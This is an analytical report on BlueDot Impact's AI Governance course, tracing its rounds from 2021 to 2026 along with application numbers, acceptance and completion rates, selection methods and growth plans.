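# BlueDot Impact's AI Governance course: applications, selection, participation and growth since 2022

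## What is the AI Governance course, and how have its rounds changed since 2022?

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. According to its *About us* page, it now has 20 staff and is headquartered in San Francisco. The AI Governance course is for people who want to help decide how governments, companies and international bodies control the most capable AI systems. Participants work through set readings and exercises on their own, then discuss them by video call in a small group with a facilitator.

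The syllabus in BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* starts with machine learning and the catastrophic risks AI might pose, then covers standards and regulation, non-proliferation and international agreements. The current version focuses on frontier AI, the most advanced models, and BlueDot refers people who want corporate compliance training elsewhere.

Since 2022 BlueDot and the group it grew out of have offered at least four quite different courses on this subject.

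### Before BlueDot: 2021 and early 2022

The course's forerunner was a seminar on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Effective Altruism Cambridge, part of a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good, organised the seminar. It wanted something better for newcomers than its existing discussion group, because people came to that group without the necessary background and did not return. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, wrote a curriculum, and ten organisers of local AI safety groups tried it out in two groups of five between January and March 2021.

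That summer the organisers opened the seminar to applicants from anywhere. It had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, three of whom worked mainly on policy. Participants had seven weekly discussions, followed by an optional four-week project. Governance was a small addition, made because some people had asked for it. The organisers put together a short reading list that replaced the last three weeks for the governance groups.

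The next intake of the programme, by then called AGI Safety Fundamentals, ran from January to March 2022 and had two tracks. One covered technical alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The other covered governance, with a full curriculum that organisers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had drawn up with Ngo. *AI Governance Course*, the announcement from late 2021, introduced the governance track as "AI Governance Fundamentals", an 11-week course taking two to four hours a week. It was to have eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project, so the two parts presumably overlapped. A facilitator and a participant both wrote publicly about the track after it ran.

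Members of the team that had run these rounds later founded BlueDot Impact as a separate organisation that would only run courses. BlueDot Impact gives the founding date as August 2022 in an account of its first years.

### The round that slipped, and the new course of July 2023

In late 2022 BlueDot advertised an alignment round for February to April 2023 and said it would run another governance course "in early 2023". It almost certainly did not, and most likely the plan slipped by about five months. BlueDot next invited applications for a governance course starting in July 2023, with a deadline of 25 June. In that invitation, it described its founders as members of the team behind "the course's previous iteration". The phrase fits the early 2022 track, and would be an odd way for BlueDot to describe a round it had itself finished a few weeks before. In its review of 2023, BlueDot mentions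 the February alignment round, an October course on pandemics and a governance course it designed during the year, but no governance round in the spring.

The new course ran for twelve weeks, from July to September 2023, and took about five hours a week. Each week for the first eight weeks, participants had up to two hours of reading, a 90-minute discussion and a one-hour Q&A with an expert. They then spent four weeks on a project. BlueDot had just renamed the whole programme from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. One set of reading notes, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, follows the course week by week, which is good evidence that this round ran as advertised.

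BlueDot Impact dates its expansion into AI governance to 2023 in its timeline, although people could apply for a governance track in December 2021. BlueDot gives no reason for this. The most likely reason is that the 2022 track belonged to another organisation's programme, whereas July 2023 was the first governance round that BlueDot ran, with a course of its own design. But BlueDot is not consistent about this, because it also lists its "first AI safety course with 400 participants" under 2022, and that year's round began in January, about seven months before BlueDot was founded. BlueDot therefore seems to have inherited the alignment track but not the governance track. In a 2025 post, BlueDot wrote that it had expanded into governance and biosecurity "by late 2024", which is true only as a latest possible date.

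### 2024 to 2026: more dates, shorter courses

The 2024 rounds again ran for twelve weeks at five hours a week. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course* describes an eight-week learning phase and a four-week project phase. Each week of the learning phase had two to three hours of preparation and a two-hour live session, which was half an hour longer than in 2023. For the project phase, BlueDot put participants into new groups with others working on similar topics.

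It gave April and August 2024 as its best estimates for the start dates and expected to repeat the course every three or four months. The April round is certain, because BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* refers to an analysis of the applications for it. The evidence for the August round comes from preparations for it. BlueDot opened applications for a "Mid 2024" course, and its *AI Governance Teaching Fellow* advertised 16-week contracts with training from 21 July. BlueDot pays Teaching Fellows to facilitate five to ten discussion groups each. Before then, facilitators had typically led one or two.

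BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track* describes a much shorter course, introduced in January 2025, that ran from Monday to Friday with two hours of independent study and a 90-minute discussion each day. BlueDot gave the total as about 15 hours, though the daily figures add up to 17.5. It listed six start dates between 13 January and 24 February and marked the last as the final round. A listing on an effective altruism site, also titled *AI Governance Fast-Track*, gave 20 places per course. The Fast-Track used an adapted version of the longer curriculum, and BlueDot still directed people with less time in any one week to the 12-week course.

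The course's history between March 2025 and the end of that year is less clear. According to BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course*, the curriculum was last updated in April 2025, and a listing called *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* offered the material for self-study. Meanwhile, BlueDot was planning a new set of courses, including one on governance, to launch from late 2025. BlueDot Impact explained that it had also given up the AI Safety Fundamentals site and moved all its courses to a single website under its own name.

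By early 2026, BlueDot was again offering a governance course with live discussion groups, now called Frontier AI Governance. BlueDot's undated summary of its work describes it as a 25-hour course, at a time when most of its courses took five days or five weeks. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* now lists about 40 hours over six days or six weeks, in six units, each with four to five hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion. The summary is probably older, which would mean that the course has grown by more than half. It gives a total of 5,000 people trained, while a copy of BlueDot's site on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists 6,000 alumni and courses of 25 to 30 hours, and BlueDot now claims more than 10,000.

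### What the numbers count

A *round* is one whole intake of the course, with its own applications and start date. A *discussion group* is the five to nine participants who meet with one facilitator. The sources use "cohort" for both. BlueDot generally uses it for a discussion group, but "Q3 2023 Cohort" in the title of the 2023 reading notes refers to a round. Mistaking the size of a discussion group for that of a round would understate the number of participants by a factor of ten or more.

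An *applicant* is anyone who submitted the application form, and the *acceptance rate* is the share of a round's applicants who were accepted. A *participant* is anyone who was accepted and started the course, whether or not they finished. *Completion* means meeting the conditions for the certificate.

The last term, *people trained*, is BlueDot's running total across all its courses, and its meaning varies. BlueDot Impact reports more than 10,000 "people trained" and, a few lines later, more than 10,000 people who "have taken" the courses. Looking back on 2023, it wrote that over 2,000 people had "graduated" from its AI safety courses. In mid-2024, it wrote that it had "supported" 2,500 people to learn about AI safety and pandemics. A person can take a course without graduating from it, and BlueDot does not say whether someone who takes two courses counts once or twice.

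Such measures can differ widely for a single intake, as they do for the summer seminar of 2021. The organisers' review gives 268 applications in one place and 258 applicants in another. The organisers accepted 168 people and call them all participants, but don't report how many never attended. About 120 of them, or 71%, came to at least three quarters of the discussions, which is the closest available figure for completion. Only 83 had filled in the feedback form by mid-November. A year later, Jamie B (2022), in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, wrote that the programme had grown from 15 to 230 to 520 participants, which puts the summer round at 230. One of BlueDot's co-founders has since given 230 as the number who *applied*. "People trained" could reasonably mean either the 120 who attended most discussions or the 168 who were accepted.

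### Why one round is hard to set beside another

The number of hours the course takes has changed between rounds. The totals below are the organisers' own where they gave one, and otherwise the advertised weekly or daily hours multiplied by the number of weeks or days. The discussion hours exclude project meetings.

| Version | Format | Total hours | Hours of live discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance track, early 2022 | 8 weeks and a 4-week project | 22–44 | not stated |
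| New course, July 2023 | 8 weeks and a 4-week project | about 60 | 12 |
| April and August 2024 | 8 weeks and a 4-week project | about 60 | 16 |
| Fast-Track, early 2025 | 5 days | about 15 | 7.5 |
| Frontier AI Governance, first description | probably 5 days or 5 weeks | 25 | about 10 |
| Frontier AI Governance, current | 6 days or 6 weeks | about 40 | 12 |

Neither the number of participants nor the number of rounds is a reliable measure of the course's growth. A participant who completed the 2024 course put in about four times as many hours as one on the Fast-Track, but each counts as one participant. The course went from two rounds a year to six Fast-Track rounds in seven weeks, but those six had 20 places each and could take at most 120 people in total, fewer than the single 2021 seminar. The current version is closest in length to the 2024 learning phase, at about 40 hours, and no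 longer includes a separate project phase.

Completion rates are even harder to compare across rounds, because the requirements changed along with the course's length. In 2024 BlueDot gave one certificate for finishing the learning phase and another for submitting a project, so the same round could have two completion rates. To complete the Fast-Track, a participant had to attend all five discussions and do the required study. This strict rule would tend to lower completion, but people have far less time to drop out in five days than in twelve weeks, and outsiders can't tell which effect is larger. A higher completion rate in 2025 than in 2024 would therefore not show that the teaching had improved.

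Record-keeping also improved over these years. BlueDot Impact admits that at the start of 2023 it did not track attendance or know whether students were doing the reading. By the end of the year it had its own video-call system, which logged who attended. Any attendance figure for the 2022 track would depend on what facilitators happened to report.

Some people have studied the curriculum, which has been public throughout, without joining a round. After 2023, BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula to run their own courses. One participant in the governance track estimated that over 95% of its value came from the reading rather than the discussions. If that is roughly true for others, people who read the material on their own got most of the course's value without applying.

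## How many people applied, took part and finished?

BlueDot has given few figures for individual rounds of the governance course. It received more than 1,100 applications for the August 2024 round, and in 2026 it was rejecting about 75% of applicants to Frontier AI Governance. It has not stated in writing how many people took part in any governance round, or what share finished. In the table, "not published" means the figure does not appear in the text of BlueDot's posts or course pages.

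| Round | Applications | Acceptance rate | Participants | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance track, early 2022 | not published | not published | not published | not published |
| July 2023 | not published | not published | not published | not published |
| April 2024 | not published | not published | not published | not published |
| August 2024 | more than 1,100 | not published | not published | not published |
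| Fast-Track, six rounds, early 2025 | not published | not published | not published (20 places each) | not published |
| AI Governance, late 2025 | not published | not published | not published | not published |
| Frontier AI Governance, 25 hours, 2026 | not published | about 25% (probably this version) | not published | not published |
| Frontier AI Governance, 40 hours, 2026 | not published | not published | not published | not published |

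The April 2024 figures may be public in chart form. BlueDot Impact's June 2024 funding appeal ends with charts of applications and students up to that month, a period that includes the April round. The text of the appeal has no counts for individual rounds.

### Estimates for 2022 and 2023

Jamie B, who helped run the 2022 programme, reported about 650 applicants and 520 participants across its alignment and governance tracks. BlueDot Impact later reported 450 applications and 342 offers for the alignment track. Subtracting these figures leaves roughly 200 applications and 180 participants for governance.

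Both results are unreliable. The 342 is the number of offers, and some of those people presumably never started, which would raise the governance number. But the 520 may well be too high. For the summer of 2021, Jamie B counted 230 participants, but the organisers' review reported 168. If the 2022 total is too high by the same proportion, the two tracks had about 380 participants in total and governance had only about 40. The subtraction also implies that the organisers accepted about 90% of governance applicants, against 76% for alignment, which would be odd in a year when they were struggling to find enough facilitators.

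BlueDot Impact's late-2023 job advert, *AI Governance Specialist*, gives the only running total for this course alone, "over 600 course graduates". Only the 2022 track and the July 2023 round had finished by then. BlueDot evidently counted both, because it dated the standalone course to 2022 in the same advert. The July 2023 round therefore had at least 420 participants if the 2022 track had 180, or at least 560 if the track had 40.

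BlueDot's totals for 2023 don't show which figure is right. In the funding appeal, BlueDot said it had trained 800 people that year, about 100 of whom were on the pandemics course. If the governance round had 560 people, that leaves only about 140 for the February alignment round, which seems too few. But in the job advert, BlueDot put the year's total at over 1,000, which is consistent with either figure. The July 2023 round therefore probably had at least 400 people, more than the alignment track had in 2022.

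"Graduates" most likely means everyone who took the course. It can't mean people with confirmed attendance, because the organisers didn't know who had attended in 2022.

### The August 2024 round

BlueDot Impact reported the 1,100 applications in a post about its advertising, dated 13 August 2024 on its *Blog*. By then it had accepted some applicants, about 15% of them through paid advertising, but it did not report how many it accepted in total. It is also unclear whether the 1,100 includes people applying to be facilitators, who used the same form as participants in 2023.

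Even so, applications had risen more than fivefold in two and a half years, if the estimate of 200 for 2022 is roughly right.

In its funding appeal, BlueDot asked for several donations of $200,000 to $400,000, each to pay for one round of a course that would train 400 students. If the August governance round had 400 places, the acceptance rate would have been roughly 36% (400 of 1,100).

This is a calculation, not a measured rate. BlueDot wrote the appeal in June, before the August applications were in, and 400 was a planning figure that could apply to any of its courses. The rate would be 27% with 300 places and 45% with 500.

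Even if 400 is correct, the calculated rate could be too high or too low. The true rate would be lower because BlueDot had more than 1,100 applications, but it could be higher because BlueDot has to accept more people than it expects to teach. In the March 2024 alignment round, 93% of people who had confirmed their place attended the first session (Jones, 2024, *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). At that rate, a round that starts with 400 people needs about 430 confirmed places, or 39% of 1,100, and still more offers because some people never confirm.

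A round of 400 was at least feasible. Jones (2024) explains in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the number of facilitators BlueDot could attract had usually limited the number of places until then. BlueDot was hiring Teaching Fellows partly to raise that limit. In groups of six to nine, 400 students would fill 45 to 67 groups. Five to fourteen Teaching Fellows could have led them all if each took five to ten groups.

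### The 2026 acceptance rate

In a post advising people on whether to apply for Frontier AI Governance, BlueDot Impact wrote that it "currently" rejected 75% of applicants, which implies an acceptance rate of about 25%. The figure seems to cover several rounds, since BlueDot also complained about a line it saw in dozens of applications every round. It did not give the number of applicants, so the rate can't be used to calculate how many people took part.

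The figure probably predates the 40-hour version. In the post, BlueDot treated its introductory course, AGI Strategy, as a prerequisite. In July 2026, it still recommended taking AGI Strategy first and described the governance course as 25 hours long. The 40-hour version requires no previous BlueDot course.

The post is unlikely to be older than 2026 either, because BlueDot Impact's course page from December 2025 was still titled simply *AI Governance*. The 25% rate therefore most likely dates from the first half of 2026 or that summer. Removing the prerequisite may have changed who applies, so the rate for the current version could be quite different.

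The 25% acceptance rate from 2026 would also be wrong for 2024, because it would give about 275 accepted applicants for the August round, well short of the 400 students BlueDot was budgeting for. The 2026 course was less than half as long as the 2024 one, and BlueDot wanted people who had already started engaging with frontier AI governance. BlueDot said most of the people it turned down were applying to the wrong course.

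In 2024, BlueDot was seeking a wider range of applicants. On the *AI Governance Course* page, it expected at least a quarter of accepted participants to fall outside the groups it had described, and it encouraged anyone who was unsure to apply. A different mix of applicants can change the acceptance rate even if the standard stays the same. In the March 2024 alignment round, for example, BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard about the course through LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, but 14% of those who came through LinkedIn adverts.

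### What counted as finishing

A reliable completion rate for the 2022 governance track almost certainly doesn't exist, because BlueDot Impact only began tracking attendance during 2023. Facilitators in 2022 had a form for reporting who came to each session, but they usually ignored it. BlueDot had its video-call system by the end of 2023, but hasn't said whether the system was ready for the July governance round. By 2024, participants logged in to each session with two clicks, which recorded their attendance, and ticked off each reading as they finished it.

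When reviewing the March 2024 alignment round, Jones tried to compare its attendance with the "attendance curves" for the governance and pandemics courses, so BlueDot has had attendance figures for the governance course since at least 2024. Jones found the comparison difficult and published no figures for the governance or pandemics course.

The conditions for a certificate are known for only two versions of the governance course. The 2024 version had separate certificates for the learning phase and the project, and BlueDot Impact required full attendance for the Fast-Track. The announcements for the 2022 and July 2023 rounds don't mention certificates. BlueDot issues certificates for its current courses and has a separate attendance policy, but it doesn't list the certificate conditions on the Frontier AI Governance course page.

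The rules BlueDot applied could also differ from the ones it advertised. It didn't settle the certificate conditions for the March 2024 alignment round until participants asked about them. People then earned a certificate if they attended almost all the learning phase sessions, or if they attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. If BlueDot treated the April 2024 governance round the same way, someone who missed most of the discussions could not have earned a certificate just by submitting a project.

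One of BlueDot's co-founders has said that the average completion rate across its courses is about 75%, but he didn't define completion. That rate could be high or low for the governance course, depending on which of these conditions for completion he meant.

### Attendance and projects on the alignment course

The closest available evidence comes from the alignment course, which in 2024 also had a learning phase followed by a project phase. The main source is *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024).

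| Alignment round | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended session 8 | not recorded | 71% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Share of projects rated high-quality | not published | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | not published | 15% | 28% |

Attendance fell slightly between March and June. Jones thought the likely cause was that BlueDot had added a session to the learning phase, making the course a week longer, so the fall doesn't show that people were less committed.

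The rise in projects is much larger. For the June round, BlueDot Impact kept people in the same discussion group for the project phase instead of moving them to new ones, as it had before. It also gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, examples of good projects, and more regular check-ins on their goals. Jones wasn't sure which of these changes had caused the increase.

The completion rate can depend more on how BlueDot defines completion than on any of this. For the March round, it would be 83% counting everyone except the 17% who dropped out, 36% counting only those who submitted a project, and about 30% counting only those who missed no more than one session. Under a rule as strict as the Fast-Track's, it might have been lower still. The 30% figure is harsh, though, because Jones counted a session as missed even if the participant made it up with another group.

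BlueDot also tried automatically removing people who missed two sessions in a row. In the March round, a bug removed some people who should have stayed. BlueDot has not said whether the 71% attendance figure includes everyone who was removed. If it doesn't, attendance among everyone who started was lower than 71%.

If a governance round had 400 participants and followed the same pattern as these two alignment rounds, roughly 270 to 285 people would have attended session 8 and roughly 145 to 200 would have submitted a project.

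### Why governance participants might differ

Governance participants may well have attended more regularly than alignment participants. BlueDot aimed the 2024 governance course at policymakers and policy researchers as well as people with technical backgrounds, so it may have had a larger share of working professionals. On the March alignment course, professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions and undergraduates 5.9. Jones suggested that professionals have more regular schedules, and that those who choose an online course may take it more seriously than the average undergraduate.

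It is harder to guess whether they would have completed more projects. Some alignment participants in senior roles told BlueDot they didn't need to do a project because they were already doing similar work in their jobs, and this could easily apply to a policymaker who works on AI. One alignment participant in national security did a project at work but couldn't share it, and government officials on the governance course might have had the same problem. PhD students, who are more used to independent research, had the highest rate of high-quality projects on the alignment course, at 27%.

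There are also reasons to expect more governance projects. Many alignment participants had trouble with implementation and wanted more help with research engineering. Some also found 20 hours too short for a substantial project. A policy paper doesn't usually require working code, so governance participants would have avoided at least the implementation problems. BlueDot had also considered writing skill when selecting people for the governance course, as experts in the field had advised, but had not yet done so for the alignment course.

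For the April 2024 governance round, the 36% from March is probably a better guide to project completion than the 50% from June. BlueDot planned to put people in that governance round into new groups for their projects, an arrangement it dropped for the June alignment round. The August governance round is harder to judge, because BlueDot planned to try a weekend hackathon that summer in place of the four-week project phase.

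## How did BlueDot choose among applicants, and who were they?

BlueDot chose people for the governance course mainly on what they wrote about their plans. In 2024, most rejections were for a weak or confusing plan, and most of the rest were for misunderstanding the purpose of the course. BlueDot has said much less about who the applicants were and has not published a breakdown by country or profession.

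The most detailed evidence on selection comes from the March 2024 alignment round. BlueDot probably selected applicants for that year's governance rounds in much the same way, because Jones described the scoring as its method for courses in general.

### How people heard of the course

At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. Jones found that in the March 2024 alignment round, recommendations still brought in about 51% of applications and 60% of accepted participants. The effective altruism community accounted for 20% of accepted participants, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours for another 15%. Search engines brought in 8%.

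Acceptance rates differed widely between these sources. BlueDot accepted 58% of applicants who had heard of the course through 80,000 Hours, but 15% of those who came from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel. Staff didn't consider the source unless an applicant mentioned it in a main answer. Jones thought applicants from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong probably did well because they already shared BlueDot's view of AI safety and had thought about how their careers could contribute. Many participants told BlueDot in interviews that they had tried to guess what it was looking for, so knowing its outlook was probably an advantage.

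BlueDot first paid to advertise the governance course for the August 2024 round, hoping to reach people outside its existing network. It attributed about 15% of the people it accepted to paid marketing, or roughly 60 people if it accepted 400.

Adverts on the news site Politico did surprisingly poorly. BlueDot blamed its designs, which had small text and so much clutter that readers couldn't tell what the adverts were for. The larger adverts got about five times the click-through rate of the smaller ones. BlueDot had also tried only three new ideas in that campaign, so it had few tested designs to choose from when it bought the more expensive Politico space.

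BlueDot tried a LinkedIn advert that promoted the course certificate. It cost less per view, click and application than any other design, but its applicants had one of the lowest acceptance rates. Cost per application is therefore a poor measure of whether an advert worked. BlueDot decided to keep using a version of the advert but target different people.

BlueDot did not publish acceptance rates for the governance adverts, but the rates for the June 2024 alignment adverts can be calculated from the costs Jones reported. Dividing the cost per application by the cost per accepted applicant gives about 33% for LinkedIn (£75.83 divided by £227.59) and 40% for Twitter (£136.82 divided by £345.30). The LinkedIn rate was 14% in the March round, when few people came through adverts.

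These results don't fit well with BlueDot Impact's claim that LinkedIn applicants in the June round were accepted at a higher rate than those from other sources. BlueDot may have been comparing LinkedIn with all the other platforms combined, since some people applied through Reddit and Blind, a forum for tech workers, but none of them were accepted. Either way, finding someone BlueDot wanted cost about £118 less through LinkedIn.

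The governance adverts were probably somewhat cheaper. BlueDot said its cost per accepted applicant on Twitter fell by about 11%, which would make it roughly £307.

All these figures depend on how BlueDot divided the credit for each applicant. If someone clicked a LinkedIn advert but had first heard of the course from a friend, BlueDot might credit LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant. Some people wrote only that they had heard of a course "from LinkedIn". BlueDot surveyed 125 such applicants to its courses in mid-2024 and got 51 replies. Of those who replied, 15 had seen an advert and 26 had seen a post by someone else.

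### From the form to a place in a group

BlueDot based most of its decisions on applicants' answers to three open-ended questions. Its advice to governance applicants suggests that it wanted to know what they had already done, what they planned to do next and how the course would help.

In 2024 BlueDot changed the application form after interviewing people who had used it. Jones reported that some applicants couldn't explain themselves properly in four sentences, so BlueDot raised the suggested limit to seven. It also stopped asking which university people had attended, because the answer didn't predict an applicant's success very well. It kept a question about demographic background, partly to check later whether it was treating people fairly.

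Staff originally scored every application by hand, usually from 1 to 5 on each of several measures. They then gave each application an overall rating on a five-step scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". BlueDot usually accepted people with a "weak yes" or "strong yes", along with some it had rated "neutral". It leaned slightly towards working professionals and away from high school students.

By July 2024 BlueDot had started using AI to score applications, after a pilot in which the AI was about as accurate as people. Staff still made every decision, and reading more than a thousand applications took them several days. They rarely used an applicant's total score, because it often differed from their own judgement. Jones worried that AI scoring could be biased against unusual applicants. BlueDot had rules for flagging them for further review, but had not rigorously tested whether the rules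 worked.

BlueDot Impact's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 15 October, describes much the same system. Staff decide what kind of person is likely to succeed on a course, write a scoring guide and check it by hand on random samples of applications. A language model then scores every application, and a person makes each decision. Applicants may have a legal right to ask for a person to redo the scoring and to contest the result.

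Applicants used to wait more than two weeks after the deadline for a decision. For the March 2024 alignment round, BlueDot sent 86% of participants' decisions within two days and the rest within nine. In *AI Governance Course*, it promised most governance applicants a decision within one to two weeks. For the Fast-Track, BlueDot closed applications on a Thursday, promised decisions by Friday and started the course on Monday.

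In the alignment round, accepted applicants confirmed their places by submitting the times they were free. BlueDot then used software to sort them into discussion groups by availability and experience. Those who offered very few hours were hard to place. BlueDot still asks for availability after people apply to Frontier AI Governance.

### Why BlueDot rejected governance applicants in 2024

Before the August 2024 round, BlueDot Impact reviewed the applications it had rejected for the previous one. Four mistakes accounted for 92% of the rejections.

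| Mistake | Share of rejected applicants | What BlueDot meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague path to impact | 37% | No clear account of how the applicant would use the course in a career that makes AI safer |
| Misunderstanding the course's focus | 32% | Wanting training in corporate governance, data protection, engineering or technical alignment |
| Overly complex path to impact | 17% | So many steps before any work on AI governance that the course was unlikely to matter |
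| Contradictory goals | 6% | Firm plans that don't fit together |

BlueDot did not explain the other 8%. Three of the four mistakes were about plans and add up to 60%, and none of the four was a lack of qualifications. An applicant with modest experience could therefore get in by explaining well what they would do next.

BlueDot made up several applications to show the difference. In one it would accept, a student about to finish a master's degree in international relations worries that AI could worsen conflicts between countries. The student hasn't decided between AI policy and climate advocacy, and wants to use the course to find out what AI policy work involves. If the student chooses AI policy, the plan is to apply to two specific fellowships and to think tanks, or try to work for a member of Congress.

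One of the made-up applicants BlueDot would turn down is a bank's compliance lawyer who will soon be responsible for making sure the bank follows the EU's AI Act and wants to learn how. The lawyer's plan is clearer and more certain than the student's, but it is about one company's compliance, and BlueDot wanted people who would shape the rules.

BlueDot looked for applicants with either a high chance of moderate success or a small chance of enormous success, and it was open to uncertainty and unusual careers. People planning several years of unrelated work could still apply, but BlueDot advised them to consider waiting until they were closer to working in AI governance.

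The percentages show how BlueDot classified its rejections, but not how much each mistake hurt an applicant's chances. BlueDot did not report how many accepted applicants had also written vague plans, so nobody outside BlueDot can tell whether vagueness usually led to rejection or was common among all applicants.

### What BlueDot wanted in 2026

The criteria had become considerably stricter by 2026. In the post where it put its rejection rate at 75%, BlueDot Impact wrote that it wanted people who had already started engaging specifically with frontier AI governance. Applicants also had to name a concrete gap in their knowledge or skills that the course would fill, and have a specific plan for afterwards. BlueDot told them to ask themselves whether they would act on that plan within six months.

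When its courses still took twelve weeks, BlueDot Impact had suggested easier questions for people considering any of them. It asked whether they cared about making a positive impact, could spare five hours a week, and were excited to work in a field where no one knows the answers, and almost any motivated person could answer yes to all three.

The student from the 2024 example would probably struggle to meet the newer criteria. In 2026, BlueDot complained about applicants whose only plan was to "apply for fellowships". The student's plan is a little more specific, but the student has done no work on AI governance and may choose climate advocacy instead.

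BlueDot also began to treat the effort in an application as evidence of how someone would behave in a discussion group. It had rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. It wanted people likely to join the institutions that govern frontier AI, and had little interest in those who just wanted another line on their CV. The 2024 certificate advert attracted many people BlueDot didn't want, perhaps because a certificate appealed to those CV-builders.

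BlueDot has changed its mind about whether applicants need to take another course first. In early 2025, the Fast-Track required BlueDot's introductory course on transformative AI or equivalent knowledge. In the 2026 post, probably written by that summer, BlueDot called AGI Strategy "a prerequisite" and warned that completing it didn't guarantee a place. By late November, BlueDot had dropped the requirement from its course page, saying only that some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks would help.

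The course page is newer than the post, so it is the better guide for people applying now. The post's other criteria may also be out of date. On the page, BlueDot now welcomes people who want to test their interest in AI governance, which is closer to its attitude in 2024.

### How well the method worked

BlueDot has admitted it probably rejected good applicants for the March 2024 alignment round. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants some months later and thought BlueDot should probably have accepted them. Their applications had shown strong skills, and their LinkedIn profiles suggested they were now seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already succeeded.

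A few cases can't show how often this happened. BlueDot also had a limited number of places, so it would have had to turn away some good applicants whatever method it used. There is some evidence that it gave those places to weaker applicants, which would be a more serious problem.

Jones compared participants rated "strong yes" with everyone else on the course:

| Result on the March 2024 alignment course | Rated "strong yes" | Other participants |
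|---|---|---|
| Recommended by their facilitator | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.04). The rating hardly predicted who would attend or do a good project. Jones suggested that the most promising applicants were keener to learn but also busier, and that these effects cancelled out.

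People rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants", which Jones saw as another sign that the ratings had some value. This comparison is circular, however, because Jones counted everyone rated "strong yes" as a strong participant. People rated "neutral" counted only if they had a good project or a facilitator's recommendation, so their share would tend to be lower even if the ratings had no predictive value.

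None of this tests the most important decision, whether to accept someone at all, because BlueDot could compare only people who had taken the course. Its ratings might separate strong applicants from very weak ones well, even if they ranked those who got in poorly.

BlueDot set a very high bar for high school students and tried to pick the most committed, but they attended an average of only 4.5 sessions, fewer than any other group. Jones considered asking future high school applicants to complete the first week's exercises before confirming their place. That would probably be a better test of commitment than the application alone, because it would show whether they do the work.

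Jones reread the applications of strong participants whom BlueDot had rated "neutral" and found that the main problem was a vague path to impact. This was also the most common reason for rejecting governance applicants in the spring of 2024, so some of that 37% were probably good candidates who had explained themselves badly. BlueDot responded by rewriting the form and publishing its advice to governance applicants. Jones thought guidance had helped by the June alignment round, though the applications were still far from perfect.

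BlueDot may have had a slightly better method of choosing participants for the governance course than for the alignment course, because at some point it gave weight to governance applicants' writing skill. The applications Jones reviewed from strong participants in the alignment course were all clear and direct. But clear writing was also one of the criteria for a high-quality project, so good writers were more likely to count as strong participants.

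### Who the applicants were

BlueDot has described the people it hoped would take the governance course much more often than the people who actually did. In its invitation to the July 2023 round and on later course pages, it named these groups:

| Version | Groups BlueDot had in mind |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | People with policy experience, people with technical backgrounds, and students or others early in their careers |
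| 2024 | Policymakers, policy researchers and people with technical backgrounds |
| Fast-Track, early 2025 | Policy professionals, technical professionals moving into governance, and students who had already studied governance |
| Late 2025 | Policy professionals, technologists moving into policy, and researchers and analysts |
| Late 2026 | Technical people, professionals in fields such as policy, law, national security and journalism, and people deciding what to do next |

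Every version lists policy and technical professionals. Students were listed in 2023 but not in 2024, when BlueDot was finding that undergraduates on its other courses often missed sessions.

In both 2023 and 2024, before choosing participants, BlueDot said in almost the same words that it expected at least 25% of them to fit none of its target groups. The figure was a forecast and an encouragement to apply, and BlueDot has never said whether it was accurate. In December 2025, BlueDot still told people outside its target groups to apply, and mentioned teachers and community leaders among its most impactful participants.

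In mid-2024, BlueDot Impact said its courses had together trained 2,000 people from 120 countries. Participants were not necessarily spread evenly across those countries. BlueDot's typical alignment participant in June 2024 was a working professional with a background in computing who lived in a rich English-speaking country, often the United States or Britain.

The March 2024 alignment round gives a rough idea of how unevenly participants were spread across countries. Among those whose country BlueDot knew, 94% of strong participants and 81% of the others came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000. Jones decided not to use country to choose applicants, because doing so would be unfair and could increase inequality.

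The governance course may have had a similar mix of countries, since in 2024 it also required good English, a webcam and a reliable internet connection. Its mix of professions was probably quite different, with more people from policy and fewer software engineers. BlueDot could check both guesses against its own records. It has asked applicants for their city, and it still asks for their ethnic origin.

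## How fast did BlueDot plan to grow, and did it?

In June 2024, BlueDot expected to train about 3,000 people that year and about 5,000 in 2025. It grew quickly but probably missed both goals, reaching roughly half to three quarters of each. These goals and the totals below cover all of BlueDot's courses. BlueDot has not published a separate target for the governance course.

### The plan of June 2024

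BlueDot Impact said in its appeal to donors that it had trained 800 people in 2023, at £1,200 per student, and expected the cost to fall to £550 per student in 2024.

Multiplying these figures gives spending of about £960,000 in 2023 and £1.65 million in 2024, so BlueDot was counting on nearly four times as many students for about 1.7 times the money. The cost of £550 per student, then about $700, is consistent with the prices BlueDot quoted to donors, which were $200,000 to $400,000 for a round of 400 students, or $500 to $1,000 each.

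Training the planned 8,000 people over two years at £550 each would cost £4.4 million, or about $5.7 million, which is more than the $5 million BlueDot was seeking to cover 2024 to 2026. BlueDot may have had earlier grants left to spend, or may have expected the cost per person to keep falling.

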